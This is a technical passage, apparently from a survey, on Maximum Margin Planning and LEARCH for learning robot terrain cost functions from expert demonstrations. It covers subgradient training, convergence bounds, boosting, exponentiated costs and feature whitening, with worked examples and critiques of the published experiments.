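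That ratio is weak evidence of the expert's preferences, because choosing D over A implies only that a grass cell costs at least 1.5 times as much as a road cell. The rest of the ratio comes from the margin, the penalty and the floor, and raising the floor to 0.5 would reduce the ratio to 3.5. MMP always returns an answer, but only further demonstrations can narrow the range of ratios consistent with the expert's choices.

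Engineers can also build in what they already know about the terrain. Ratliff and colleagues suggest penalising the weights' distance from a prior guess instead of from zero. Engineers can give certain state-action pairs a high loss, so that the demonstration must beat any route through them by a wide margin. They can also impose constraints directly, for instance that one kind of ground must cost at least twice as much as another.

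### The 2006 experiments

Ratliff and colleagues tested MMP on overhead maps divided into square cells, with moves to the eight neighbouring cells and A* as the planner. They squared the hinge loss and divided it by the square of the demonstration's length, so that long paths would not dominate.

In their first experiment, Ratliff and colleagues used a single satellite image. They sorted its colours into five classes and added blurred copies of the resulting feature maps, so that a cell's cost could depend on what was near it. They trained MMP on a single path that followed a road in one run, and on a single path that kept to the trees, as if the traveller wanted to hide, in another. They then applied each learned cost function to a part of the image held out of training. A* followed the roads there with the first cost function and went through the trees with the second. Both runs used the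 same features, so the difference came from the demonstration alone. The result shows clearly what the method is for, but the evidence is a pair of pictures, which the researchers describe as qualitative.

The second experiment used laser scans of an area taken from a helicopter. The features included the mean and standard deviation of elevation, reflected signal strength, hue, and saturation, along with measures of the local shape of the laser returns. On held-out terrain, the learned paths often matched the teacher's. Where they differed, they still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass. The lowest-cost paths under the augmented costs were generally worse than the final ones, which is expected if the augmentation works as intended, because the planner performs better without it.

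Ratliff and colleagues also used the laser data to compare MMP with two other ways of learning from a teacher. One was a classifier that predicted which neighbouring cell to enter next, using the same local features as MMP plus the distance and direction to the goal. It typically predicted 70% to 85% of the moves correctly, but its paths matched the training examples poorly. Even at 85%, it would get ten moves in a row right only about one time in five if errors were independent. Accuracy per move is an imperfect measure, though, because a path can make the same diagonal and straight moves in a different order and end up in the same place. The loss on held-out paths is more informative, and the classifier's was much larger than that of either other method. But Ratliff and colleagues say they found it hard to design good features for the classifier, so better features might have narrowed the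 gap.

In the other comparison, a trainer labelled regions of the map as low, medium or high cost, and a regression learned to predict the labels from the features. The trainer had the advantages of knowing the planner well, being able to retrain repeatedly after watching the results, and having already seen MMP's cost maps for the same data. The resulting cost maps looked right, but A* planned significantly worse paths on them than on MMP's, and their loss on held-out paths was higher.

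A cost map can look right and still produce the wrong path because the path depends on the exact ratios between costs. In the three-route example, weights of 1 for road and 1.4 for grass correctly give grass the higher cost, but D costs 6 and A costs 5.6, so the planner crosses the grass. A person labelling regions cannot easily see this, whereas MMP runs the planner at every training step and corrects the costs until the path changes.

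The comparison with regression on labelled costs gives the best support among the 2006 results for training through the planner, because the regression had more information and still did worse. However, the comparison rests on one graph for one data set, and the graph measures the kind of loss that MMP, unlike the regression, was trained to reduce. Ratliff and colleagues did not run Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching method on either data set, so their case against it was purely theoretical.

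### Imitating the output

Ratliff and colleagues compare feature matching to generative learning and MMP to discriminative learning. A generative model of handwriting describes how a writer who intends a certain letter produces a pattern of ink, and recognises a letter by working backwards from the ink. A discriminative model learns only to assign the right letter to the pattern. Generative models require stronger assumptions about where the data come from. Feature matching likewise suits cases where the expert acts almost optimally in the MDP and a policy can nearly match the expert's expected features. MMP aims only to reproduce the expert's output, without assuming that the expert was minimising any cost. It uses the MDP to ensure that the predicted decisions fit together into a plan.

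Feature matching requires stronger assumptions but gives a stronger guarantee, because a plan that matches the expert's summed features also matches the expert's performance under any cost function linear in those features. MMP controls only the loss. If the loss counts cells off the demonstrated route, a detour through two cells of pond has the same loss as one through two cells of gravel, unless the engineer has assigned the pond a higher loss. Under feature matching, the two detours would have different feature sums if the features include water.

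In their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) present MMP as a generalisation of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm that adds a variable margin and slack. They stress that when no weights make a suboptimal expert look best, the original algorithm can return a weight vector of zero, which is useless for planning. Slack allows MMP to return informative weights in this case.

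In the example of the driver who covers eleven cells of track where ten would do, suppose the only other route is twenty cells long, the three routes share no cells, and distance is the only feature, with weight $w$. Abbeel and Ng's criterion maximises the smaller of $10w-11w$ and $20w-11w$. Any positive weight makes the first negative and any negative weight makes the second negative, so the best choice is zero. MMP instead minimises the larger of two violations, $11w-(10w-10)=w+10$ for the shorter route and $11w-(20w-20)=20-9w$ for the longer one. The larger violation is smallest at $w=1$, where the two are equal. With this weight, as with any positive weight, the planner takes the ten-cell route.

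The slack is useful here only because the map includes a route much worse than the driver's. If the ten-cell route were the only alternative, the violation would be $w+10$, and training would reduce it by lowering $w$ to its minimum allowed value. MMP does not require experts to be optimal, but a demonstration that is longer than necessary can still distort the costs it learns.

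## 2006 to 2013: training with subgradients and a planner

The MMP objective $R(w)$ has kinks where its gradient is undefined, so Ratliff and colleagues minimized it with the subgradient method, an older technique for convex functions. Each step requires only one plan per map.

### One plan gives a subgradient

A subgradient of a convex function $h$ at $w$ is any vector $g$ that satisfies

$$h(w')\;\ge\;h(w)+g^\top(w'-w)\qquad\text{for all } w'.$$

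In one dimension, the right-hand side is a straight line that touches the function at $w$ and never rises above it. If the function is smooth at $w$, the line's slope must be the gradient, but at a kink many slopes are possible.

Write $r_i(w)$ for the structured hinge loss of example $i$, and let $\mu_i^*$ be the plan with the lowest augmented cost under $w$. Under other weights $w'$, some other plan may be cheaper, so the lowest augmented cost is at most that of $\mu_i^*$. Therefore

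$$r_i(w')\;\ge\;w'^\top F_i\mu_i-\big(w'^\top F_i-l_i^\top\big)\mu_i^*\;=\;r_i(w)+(w'-w)^\top F_i(\mu_i-\mu_i^*).$$

This is the definition above with $g=F_i(\mu_i-\mu_i^*)$, so the feature difference used in the three-route example is indeed a subgradient. Averaging over the examples and adding the gradient of the penalty on large weights gives

$$g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n F_i(\mu_i-\mu_i^*)+\lambda w .$$

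If several plans tie, any of them can be used. Squaring the hinge loss, as in the 2006 experiments, multiplies each example's difference by twice its hinge loss, so the worst-fitting demonstrations have the most influence.

### The training loop

1. Start with weights of zero, or with small permitted weights if the planner requires positive costs.
2. On each map, compute the cost of every state-action pair from its features and subtract its loss.
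3. Run the planner on these augmented costs.
4. Sum the features along the demonstrated path and along the planner's path, and subtract the second sum from the first.
5. Average the differences over all maps and add $\lambda w$.
6. Multiply the result by the step size $\alpha_t$ and subtract it from the weights.
7. Project the weights back onto the permitted set and return to step 2.

Cells that both paths cross cancel out in step 4. If the planner returns the demonstration on every map, only the penalty changes the weights, and it shrinks them until some margin fails again.

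The engineer has to set the step sizes in advance, because choosing each step to lower the objective as much as possible can leave the method stuck at a kink that is not the minimum. With sizes set in advance, the objective sometimes rises, so the 2007 version returns the best weights rather than the last ones. Ratliff and colleagues often used $\alpha_t=r/(t+m)$ or $r/\sqrt{t+m}$, where $r$ sets the overall size and $m$ controls how sharply the early steps shrink. Both sequences shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, so the weights can still travel any distance.

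### Keeping every cost positive

A* often estimates the remaining cost as the remaining distance times the lowest possible cell cost. If that lowest cost is zero, the estimate is zero too, and A* searches as widely as Dijkstra's algorithm. MMP therefore needs a minimum cell cost above zero, not just non-negative costs.

Putting the floor on the weights, as in the three-route example, excludes useful cost functions. Suppose one feature equals 1 in every cell and another equals 1 only on roads. Weights of (1, −0.6) give a cost of 1 off the road and 0.4 on it, which is perfectly acceptable to A*, yet a floor on the weights would forbid the −0.6. The alternative is to put the floor on the cost of each state-action pair. Ratliff and colleagues find the pair that falls furthest short, correct the weights for it, and repeat. For a pair with features $f$ and a floor of $c_{\min}$, the smallest sufficient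 correction is

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w+\frac{c_{\min}-w^\top f}{\|f\|^2}\,f .$$

With weights of (0.5, −0.7) and a floor of 0.1, a road cell costs −0.2. The correction adds 0.15 to each weight, which raises the cost to exactly 0.1. To keep the augmented costs positive as well, the floor for each pair has to include its loss.

None of these repeated corrections moves the weights further from any permitted weight vector. The convergence proof requires only this, so it holds even when the corrections don't end at the nearest permitted weights. Later nonlinear versions of MMP avoid projection by exponentiating the cost function.

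### Fixed and shrinking steps

Let $C$ be an upper limit on the length of the subgradients and $w^*$ the optimal weights. For a constant step $\alpha\le1/\lambda$, Ratliff and colleagues prove that

$$\|w_t-w^*\|^2\;\le\;(1-\alpha\lambda)^t\,\|w_0-w^*\|^2+\frac{\alpha C^2}{\lambda}.$$

The first term shrinks by the same factor at every step, which is called a linear rate. The second term does not shrink, so convergence is guaranteed only to a region around the optimum.

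The example of the driver who covers eleven cells where ten would do shows why. Without the penalty, the hinge loss is the larger of $w+10$ and $20-9w$, which has its minimum at $w=1$. The slope is −9 to the left of the minimum and 1 to the right. With a constant step size of 0.1, a weight of 0.95 jumps to 1.85, falls by 0.1 in each of the next nine steps until it is back at 0.95, and then jumps again.

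At the largest permitted step, $\alpha=1/\lambda$, the theorem bounds the distance to the optimum by $C/\lambda$. This bound adds no information, because the penalty curves the objective enough that any weights with subgradients no longer than $C$ are already that close. A step a hundred times smaller shrinks the region's radius to a tenth, but the bound's first term may need about 460 steps to shrink to the size of the second. Steps of the form $r/t$ do converge to the optimum, but at a slower than linear rate.

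### Learning from one map at a time

The subgradient method also works when maps arrive one by one. The robot plans a path on each new map, sees the path the expert would have taken, and makes one update, with step size $1/(i\lambda)$ after map $i$. Let $L_i$ be the loss of the path it planned. The 2006 theorem states that if some weight vector $w^*$ meets every margin on all $n$ maps, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^n L_i\;\le\;\frac1\lambda(1+\ln n)+n\lambda\|w^*\|^2 .$$

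Setting $\lambda=\sqrt{1+\ln n}\,/\,(\|w^*\|\sqrt n)$ makes the two terms equal. Each is then $\|w^*\|\sqrt{n(1+\ln n)}$, so the total is at most

$$2\,\|w^*\|\sqrt{n(1+\ln n)} .$$

The 2006 paper omits the 2 from this bound, and Ratliff and colleagues repeated the smaller constant in 2007. The error may be in the first formula, since halving both its terms would produce the printed constant. The growth rate is the same with either constant. The bound on the average loss per map falls by a factor of about seven between 100 maps and 10,000. Choosing $\lambda$ this way requires knowing $n$ and the length of $w^*$ beforehand.

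A more serious problem is the claim that the bound does not depend on the size of the policy. The theorem requires only that the feature vector in each state have length at most 1. Suppose the expert's route has 100 road cells, the only alternative has 100 grass cells, and the loss counts cells off the expert's route. Weights of 0 for road and 1 for grass meet the margin and have length 1, so the corrected bound for the first map is 2. But training starts from zero weights, which give both routes a cost of 0, so the planner may choose the grass, for a loss of 100. The bound holds only if the limit applies to differences between the summed features of whole plans. The bound then depends on the length of the paths, though still not on the number of states or possible plans.

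The 2007 version drops the assumption that some weights meet every margin. It adds the total hinge loss of $w^*$ to the bound, so in the long run the average loss is no higher than the average hinge loss of the best fixed weights. A similar bound applies to new maps if all the maps are independent draws from one distribution and the robot uses the average of all the weight vectors from training.

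### Other ways to minimise the same objective

In 2007 Ratliff and colleagues compared subgradient training with CPLEX, a commercial solver for quadratic programmes, on the task of labelling points in laser scans as building, tree or shrub. CPLEX needed so much memory that the training set contained only about 30,000 of the 20 million available points. On this set, the plain subgradient method took about 65 minutes, roughly the training time reported for CPLEX, to get below the objective value that CPLEX had reached. A variant that also estimated the curvature of the objective took 15 minutes. CPLEX was solving a relaxed version of the problem, so the times are not strictly comparable. The clearer benefit was in memory use, which for subgradient training grows only in proportion to the number of training points.

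Several other optimisers minimise the same kind of objective. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted distance from the best objective value, and the rates omit constants that depend on the features and the penalty.

| Method | Planner calls to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Subgradient, all maps at each step | about $n/\varepsilon$ | cheapest augmented plans |
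| Subgradient, one map at each step | about $1/\varepsilon$, apart from logarithms | a cheapest augmented plan |
| Cutting planes with one slack variable | about $n/\varepsilon$ | cheapest augmented plans and a small quadratic programme at each step |
| Extragradient | linear rate | planning as a linear programme, with a quadratic flow solver |
| Block-coordinate Frank-Wolfe | about $1/\varepsilon$ | a cheapest augmented plan |

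The extragradient method, which Taskar, Lacoste-Julien and Jordan published in 2006, treats training as a game between the weights and the alternative plans and adjusts both at once. Ratliff and colleagues say it converges at a linear rate. But as Joachims and colleagues point out, its projection steps require a special solver for flows with quadratic costs, so A* can't perform them. Cutting-plane methods work with any exact planner and make better use of each plan, because every step optimises over all the constraints collected so far.

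Pegasos, published in 2007 for ordinary two-class SVMs, takes subgradient steps on randomly chosen examples with step size $1/(\lambda t)$. Online MMP uses the same schedule on a stream of maps. Each step of such methods takes little computation, but *Block-Coordinate Frank-Wolfe Optimization for Structural SVMs* (Lacoste-Julien, Jaggi and colleagues, 2012) describes them as frustrating in practice because results depend heavily on the step sizes and nothing indicates when to stop.

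Their own algorithm works on the dual problem, where the weight vector is a sum of one contribution per example. Each contribution is an average of feature differences between alternative plans and the demonstration. At each step, the algorithm picks a random example, finds its lowest-cost augmented plan, and moves that example's contribution part of the way towards the new plan's feature difference. The dual objective is quadratic, so a formula gives the best fraction to move. The algorithm also provides a duality gap, an upper limit on how far the current weights' objective value is from the best, although computing it requires a pass over all examples.

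When the algorithm updates all examples together, moving by a fraction $\rho$ is identical to taking a subgradient step of size $\rho/\lambda$. The dual adds a better way to choose the step size, which helped most during the first few passes through the data in the experiments of Lacoste-Julien and colleagues. *A Multi-Plane Block-Coordinate Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Training Structural SVMs* (2014) offers a variant for cases where planning takes up most of the running time. It reuses the results of earlier searches between calls. The formulas assume unrestricted weights, so they don't apply directly when MMP has to keep costs positive for A*.

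### Planners that miss the worst violation

All these guarantees weaken if the planner is approximate, as it often has to be for robots with many joints. If the planner misses the worst violation, a cutting-plane method can stop while some margin constraints are still violated, and a subgradient method subtracts the features of the wrong plan.

In 2007, Ratliff and colleagues proved that if an approximate search always achieves at least a fraction $\eta$ of the best possible value, the vector it produces satisfies the subgradient inequality with an error of at most $1-\eta$ times that best value. They also proved that if the subgradients of the whole training objective are off by at most 10% of its value, the upper bound on the long-run average loss rises by only about 11% (a factor of 1/0.9). They acknowledge that the two results do not connect.

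Because the objective measures a difference between two costs, a small planning error can be large relative to the hinge loss. Suppose the demonstration costs 100 and the cheapest augmented plan costs 98, giving a hinge loss of 2. A planner that guarantees a cost within 5% of the minimum may return a plan with an augmented cost of 102.9. The error of 4.9 is more than twice the hinge loss, and the update then uses a plan that already satisfies its margin. Training code can at least detect this case, because the demonstration is itself a valid plan and costs less than the one the planner found.

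Kulesza and Pereira, in *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference*, built two small labelling problems in which approximate search makes learning fail. One has three connected nodes with two possible labels each, and each pair of nodes has one label in common. Three numbers, such as 4, 3 and 3, give the scores for matching each pair, and the correct answer matches the pair with the highest number. Only one pair can match at a time, so exact search with equal weights always finds the correct answer, which scores 4 here. A linear programming relaxation also allows each node to take half of each of its labels. This gives half of every score, $(4+3+3)/2=5$, which is higher than the correct answer's score. Kulesza and Pereira show that no weights give the correct answer for all three orderings of the numbers, even though the relaxation never overestimates the best score by more than 50%.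 Ordinary path planning avoids this failure because the linear programme for a shortest path always has an optimal solution that is a single path.

In their other problem, suitable weights exist but training moves away from them. The approximate search, loopy belief propagation, passes messages around a network with loops and gives two of its four nodes about 9% too much influence. With this search, weights of (1, −1) label both training examples correctly. The perceptron, which updates weights as MMP does but without the loss or the penalty, changes them by (−0.05, 0.05) in every pass and never reaches suitable weights.

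The relaxation does guarantee that the perceptron makes a limited number of mistakes if some weights score each correct answer above every alternative, including the fractional ones, by a margin. This holds because the relaxation is an exact search over a larger set of answers. Similar reasoning applies to a planner that searches exactly over a fixed, restricted set of paths. Its hinge loss is still convex and its subgradients are exact, although the hinge loss may no longer bound the true loss if the demonstration is outside the set. A planner that stops when time runs out has no such guarantee, because the set of paths it searches changes with the weights.

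Training can also target the search itself. *Learning as Search Optimization*, which Daumé and Marcu first published in 2005, trains the weights that guide an approximate search. The method has a mistake bound if some weights lead the search to the right decisions. *A learning error analysis for structured prediction with approximate inference* (2017) concludes that approximate search can match exact search in learning error. Its experiments covered text classification, sequence labelling and parsing, but not planning.

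## 2006 to 2009: boosted nonlinear cost functions

MMP sets the weights, but an engineer still has to supply features whose weighted sum makes a good cost function. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006) calls linearity "arguably the most restrictive assumption" of the framework and reports that choosing good features takes substantial effort. The theoretical guarantees only compare the learned costs with the best linear costs, which may themselves be poor. Between 2006 and 2009 the group developed methods that build a nonlinear cost function during training.

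### The limits of a weighted sum

Suppose the only feature, apart from a constant, is the brightness of an aerial photograph, from 0 for black to 1 for white. If the roads are mid-grey and lie between dark trees and pale boulders, no linear cost function gives the roads the lowest cost, because a straight line is always lowest at one end. The engineer would have to add another feature, such as how far the brightness is from a typical road's.

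A linear cost function can also rank the terrain correctly but span too small a range. Suppose lighter ground is always better, and the brightness $b$ is 0.8 for roads and 0.6 for grass, but the map also contains a white roof at 1.0. Any linear cost that falls with brightness and stays positive on the roof makes grass less than twice as costly as road, so the planner will never take a road that is twice as long as the way across the grass. The function $e^{-15b}$ is positive everywhere and makes grass about 20 times as costly as road.

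Kernels, which Taskar and colleagues used for handwriting, would also make MMP nonlinear. But Ratliff and colleagues warn that kernel versions can take extreme amounts of memory and computation. They instead chose boosting, which builds a complicated function by adding up simple ones, each fitted to correct the errors of the sum so far.

### Gradient descent on a function

Mason and colleagues, and separately Friedman, had shown in 1999 that boosting is a form of gradient descent in which the thing being adjusted is a whole function. To apply this to MMP, replace the linear cost $w^\top f$ with an arbitrary function $c(f)$ of the feature vector. Without the penalty on large weights, the objective is

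$$R[c]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\sum_{s,a}c(f_i^{sa})\,\mu_i(s,a)-\min_{\mu\in G_i}\sum_{s,a}\big(c(f_i^{sa})-l_i^{sa}\big)\mu(s,a)\Big),$$

where $f_i^{sa}$ and $l_i^{sa}$ are the feature vector and the loss of a state-action pair on map $i$.

Now raise the cost of one particular feature vector by a small amount. The demonstration's cost rises by that amount for every visit it makes to cells with that vector, and the cost of the cheapest augmented plan $\mu_i^*$ rises by the same amount for each of its own visits. The slope of the objective at that vector is therefore the first number of visits minus the second. Collecting these slopes for all vectors and reversing the sign gives the direction of descent:

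$$-\nabla R[c]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu_i^*(s,a)-\mu_i(s,a)\big)\,\delta_{f_i^{sa}} .$$

Here $\delta_f$ is a spike at the point $f$ in feature space. The spikes point up at feature vectors on the planned path, whose costs should rise, and down at those on the demonstrated path, whose costs should fall. The spikes cancel at feature vectors that both paths visit equally often.

The spikes are useless on a new map, where hardly any cell will have exactly the same feature vector as a cell seen in training. So the method looks for an ordinary function $h$, from some set $\mathcal H$ of simple functions, that agrees with the spikes as well as possible:

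$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_j\alpha_j\,y_j\,h(f_j).$$

The label $y_j$ is $+1$ for a vector from the planned path and $-1$ for one from the demonstration, and $\alpha_j$ is the number of visits. If $h$ can only output $+1$ or $-1$, maximising $\sum_j\alpha_jy_jh(f_j)$ is a weighted classification problem, and any standard classifier can solve it. Alternatively, $h$ can be fitted by regression, minimising $\sum_j\alpha_j(y_j-h(f_j))^2$. Expanding the square shows that this maximises the same sum minus $\tfrac12\sum_j\alpha_jh(f_j)^2$, and the subtracted term keeps the outputs of $h$ from growing too large.

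### MMPBoost

The 2006 method, MMPBoost, uses each fitted function as a new feature. It trains linear MMP on the current features and runs the planner on the augmented costs. It then fits a small decision tree that separates the cells on the planned path from those on the demonstrated path. The tree's output on every cell of every map is added as a feature, and linear MMP refits all the weights.

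Ratliff and colleagues first tested MMPBoost on paths that people drew on overhead images. The features were a greyscale image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. Linear MMP produced a map with nearly uniform high costs, so its planner went almost straight to the goal. With regression trees of ten leaves, MMPBoost followed the human paths well on an image of a different area, and the first feature it learned was largely a road detector. The researchers were surprised that it also did better than linear MMP did when given extra features that engineers had designed for this imagery. These results are good evidence that the trees could represent something that a weighted sum of the original features could not, although they come from one type of terrain.

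The second test used 301 examples from several kilometres of driving by an experienced operator, who controlled a large robot remotely over rough outdoor terrain. The robot's sensors supplied the features. Nobody had recorded the operator's intentions, so Ratliff and colleagues assumed that the next 10 metres driven were the path the operator had planned. Within a few rounds, the average loss was well below the loss of the robot's existing cost system, which engineers had tuned over weeks of field testing. However, the published curve shows loss on the examples in the data set, with no separate test set, and the engineers had not tuned their system to copy this operator.

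In the third test, the demonstrations came from another planner. Planning each footstep of a walking robot is slow, and A* searches faster if it has a good estimate of the remaining cost. Ratliff and colleagues ran a footstep planner over random terrain and trained a simple two-dimensional planner to reproduce the robot's body movements. The simple planner then supplied the estimates. On 90 held-out problems for a two-legged robot, the footstep planner searched on average 123 times as many nodes with a straight-line estimate as with the learned one, and 20 times as many with a hand-engineered estimate. A few very large ratios pull these averages up, but the search was faster with the learned estimate on every problem. With the estimates inflated by a factor of about 2.5, as is usual in practice, the gains were about tenfold, and the plans had slightly higher costs. For a four-legged robot,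 the gains were only two- to fourfold.

MMPBoost can add features but cannot discard irrelevant ones. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran it on a simulated highway with many features unrelated to the expert's driving. For a law-abiding expert, MMPBoost mispredicted 27.2% of actions, compared with 27.0% for linear MMP and 22.9% for their own method. The expert drove at an average speed of 2.4, while the policies learned by both MMP and MMPBoost soon slowed to about 1. Starting MMPBoost with just one relevant feature, for speed, reduced the error to 24.1%, but the car then sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, which the expert did not do.

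Levine and colleagues suggest that the trees do poorly because they are trained only on the cells on two paths, whereas their own method considers the whole state space. Levine and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but they tried a variety of settings for MMPBoost, and their explanation fits how MMPBoost works. With many irrelevant features, some will differ between any two paths by chance.

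### LEARCH

MMPBoost had to run linear MMP inside every round to keep costs positive, because an arbitrary function is much harder to project than a weight vector. In 2009, Ratliff and colleagues described a simpler solution, which they had first tried in 2007. They apply the corrections to the logarithm of the cost and exponentiate the result before planning. They call the family of methods LEARCH, for "learning to search". The exponentiated version works as follows:

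1. Set the log-cost $s(f)$ to zero for every feature vector, so that every cell costs 1.
2. On each map, compute the cost $e^{s(f)}$ of every state-action pair and subtract its loss.
3. Run the planner on these augmented costs.
4. Label the feature vectors on the planner's path $+1$ and those on the demonstrated path $-1$, weighting each by its number of visits.
5. Fit a classifier or regressor $h_t$ to the labelled vectors from all maps.
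6. Add $\alpha_th_t$ to the log-cost, where $\alpha_t$ is the step size, and return to step 2.
7. After the last round, use $e^{s(f)}$ as the cost function.

The three-route example from the account of MMP shows how this differs from linear training. The expert takes route D, with 6 road cells. Route A has 4 grass cells, and route B has 3 road and 2 grass cells. In the first round the planner chooses A, so the road cells get the label $-1$ and the grass cells $+1$. A regressor can fit these labels exactly. With a step size of 0.5, training goes as follows:

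| Log-costs (road, grass) | Costs (road, grass) | Costs of D, A, B | Augmented costs of D, A, B | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1, 1 | 6, 4, 5 | 6, 0, 3 | 6 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.61, 1.65 | 3.6, 6.6, 5.1 | 3.6, 2.6, 3.1 | 1.0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.37, 2.72 | 2.2, 10.9, 6.5 | 2.2, 6.9, 4.5 | 0 |

After two rounds both margins hold. The planner then returns the demonstration, every road cell gets both labels, and the best fit is zero, so the costs stop changing. Linear MMP's second step gave the road a negative cost and needed a projection, but here lowering the log-cost moves the cost closer to zero and keeps it positive.

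Exponentiation also widens the range of costs, because each round multiplies them instead of adding to them. Five rounds like those above would give log-costs of ±2.5 and make grass about 150 times as costly as road. Adding the same corrections to ordinary costs would give 3.5 for grass and −1.5 for road. Ratliff and colleagues argue that robots need this range because most ground is fairly easy and a little of it is very bad. They borrowed the idea from exponentiated gradient descent, an older method that favours weight vectors with a few large values and many small ones.

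Exponentiation doesn't keep the loss-augmented costs positive, so the engineer still has to scale the loss or set a minimum for those costs, as in linear MMP.

### How far the guarantees reach

Exponentiated updates do not follow the gradient exactly, so Ratliff and colleagues checked that they at least point the right way. Let $g$ be the functional gradient at the cost function $c$. A step of size $\lambda$ multiplies $c$ by $e^{-\lambda g}$, which changes it by $v=c\,(e^{-\lambda g}-1)$. Their theorem states that this change has a positive inner product with the direction of descent, $-g$:

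$$-\int g(x)\,v(x)\,dx=\int g(x)\,c(x)\big(1-e^{-\lambda g(x)}\big)\,dx>0\quad\text{unless } g \text{ is zero}.$$

Since $1-e^{-\lambda g}$ has the same sign as $g$ and $c$ is always positive, the product is never negative.

Ratliff and colleagues conclude that some range of step sizes always lowers the objective. This follows where the objective is smooth, but not at the kinks of the MMP objective. As they point out, the theorem also assumes that the method uses $g$ itself, while in practice it uses a classifier or regressor that approximates $g$.

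Working with log-costs also loses convexity, because the objective is convex in $c$ but not in $s=\log c$. Suppose the demonstration has a cost of 5 and the only alternative has a loss of 1. If the alternative's cost is 1, the hinge loss is $5-(1-1)=5$, and if its cost is 6, the hinge loss is 0. Halfway between these on the log scale, the alternative's cost is $\sqrt6\approx2.45$ and the hinge loss is 3.55, but a convex function could be at most 2.5 there. This would do little harm if training could set the log-cost of each feature vector separately, because changing the scale creates no new local minima. But a linear function or a few trees tie the costs of different vectors together, so training may settle on suboptimal costs.

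Even with ordinary costs, boosting may not reach the minimum. Grubb and Bagnell (2011), in *Generalized Boosting Algorithms for Convex Optimization*, note that nobody had proved that boosted MMP converges, and give a small example of how plain boosting fails on objectives with kinks. The objective is $2|f(x_1)|+|f(x_2)|$, and each simple function can change $f$ at only one of the two points. The slope is twice as steep at $x_1$, so boosting always adjusts $f(x_1)$, overshooting back and forth, and never changes $f(x_2)$, however large the error there.

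One of Grubb and Bagnell's two remedies saves the part of the gradient that the simple function failed to fit and adds it to the next round's gradient. In the example, the saved part at $x_2$ outweighs the slope at $x_1$ by the third round. The other remedy fits more functions to the gradient in each successive round. Grubb and Bagnell proved that both converge, provided that the simple functions always capture at least a fixed share of the gradient. They tried all three versions on an MMP planning problem, but the plain method failed clearly only on two standard classification data sets. The theoretical risk to planners has therefore not been well measured in practice.

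### Feature scaling

Margin methods can also be sensitive to how the features are scaled, whether or not the costs are close to linear. Neu and Szepesvári (2007) argued in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* that Abbeel and Ng's feature matching works only if the features are on the right scales. Suppose the expert's summed features are (0, 1) and the learner's are (−0.1, 1). If the true reward weights both features equally, the learner earns 90% of what the expert does. If it weights the first feature a hundred times as heavily, the same feature sums still earn the expert 1 but earn the learner $-10+1=-9$.

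They also tested this on a 10 by 10 grid with five features, using Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm. Mixing the features with a random matrix raised its mean error from 0.047 to 0.070, while their own method's error stayed below 0.006. But the deviation in the max-margin errors was 0.148 before the mixing, so the averages alone are weak evidence that the mixing caused the increase, and the theoretical argument is stronger.

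Neu and Szepesvári did not test MMP and said only that it used similar ideas, but Ratliff and colleagues accepted that linear MMP had the same problem, which comes from the penalty on $\|w\|^2$. Suppose slope runs from 0 to 30 degrees and vegetation cover from 0 to 1. To vary the cost by 3 over its full range, slope needs a weight of 0.1 and vegetation a weight of 3, so the penalty for using vegetation is 900 times as large. The learner will therefore use slope to fit the demonstrations wherever it can, merely because of the units.

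The simplest form of LEARCH removes this dependence. It fits a linear function $h(f)=u^\top f$ to the labels in each round. The least-squares criterion is then quadratic in $u$, and setting its gradient to zero gives

$$u=C^{-1}\sum_iF_i(\mu_i^*-\mu_i),\qquad C=\sum_iF_i\,\mathrm{diag}(\mu_i+\mu_i^*)\,F_i^\top .$$

The sum on the left is the step linear MMP would take, ignoring the step size and the penalty. Each entry of the matrix $C$ is the product of two features, summed over all cells on the two paths. Ratliff and colleagues call $C$ an adaptive whitening matrix because multiplying by its inverse corrects for differences in the features' scales and for correlations between them, and because it changes as the planned paths change.

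With a single feature, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the feature and the sum by 100 and $C$ by 10,000, so the weight $u$ becomes 100 times smaller and $u f$ is unchanged. The same holds if any invertible matrix $A$ mixes the features, as in Neu and Szepesvári's test, because $u$ becomes $(A^\top)^{-1}u$ and the two changes cancel. The reply is therefore exact as long as $C$ has an inverse. If the features are nearly redundant, like several blurs of one image, the inverse is unstable, and the usual fix of adding a constant to the diagonal of $C$ makes the result depend somewhat on units again.

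Whitening does not help with the harder case Neu and Szepesvári raised, where the features cannot express the true reward. When they added random noise to the features, the max-margin error rose to 0.247, compared with 0.016 for their own method.

### Log-linear and linear costs compared

A sum of linear functions is linear, so after any number of rounds the cost function is $e^{w^\top f}$, with one weight vector to store. For given weights, exponentiation doesn't change which of two cells costs more, so anything this log-linear function can do that a linear one cannot must come from the ratios between costs. If brightness is the only feature, for example, neither function can give mid-grey roads the lowest cost.

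Ratliff and colleagues compared linear MMP with the log-linear version on an overhead image, using only blurred greyscale copies as features. They kept the features simple to bring out the difference between the methods. Linear MMP again found costs with a very small range, and its planner took nearly the shortest path. Within 6 rounds, the log-linear version learned costs that reproduced the expert's behaviour on a held-out region. Within 20 rounds, it also reached a substantially lower value of the training objective than linear MMP did in 300.

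The gap in speed cannot all be credited to exponentiation, because the log-linear version also used the whitening matrix, while linear MMP used plain subgradient steps with projection. In a second, fairer comparison, both versions were trained by boosting linear functions, with a minimum value to keep the linear costs positive. This comparison also used richer features, including colour classes and texture. The log-linear version again had a clearly lower loss on validation paths, most likely because of its wider range of costs, since the two were trained so similarly.

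### Choosing the regressor and when to stop

The regressor determines what kinds of cost function LEARCH can learn. For maps made from overhead data, Ratliff and colleagues tried linear functions, neural networks, regression trees and a mixture of linear functions and trees. The nonlinear regressors often overfitted, doing better than linear ones on the training paths but worse on the validation paths. They were also slower, because every tree or network in the sum has to be evaluated on every cell, both in training and on the robot.

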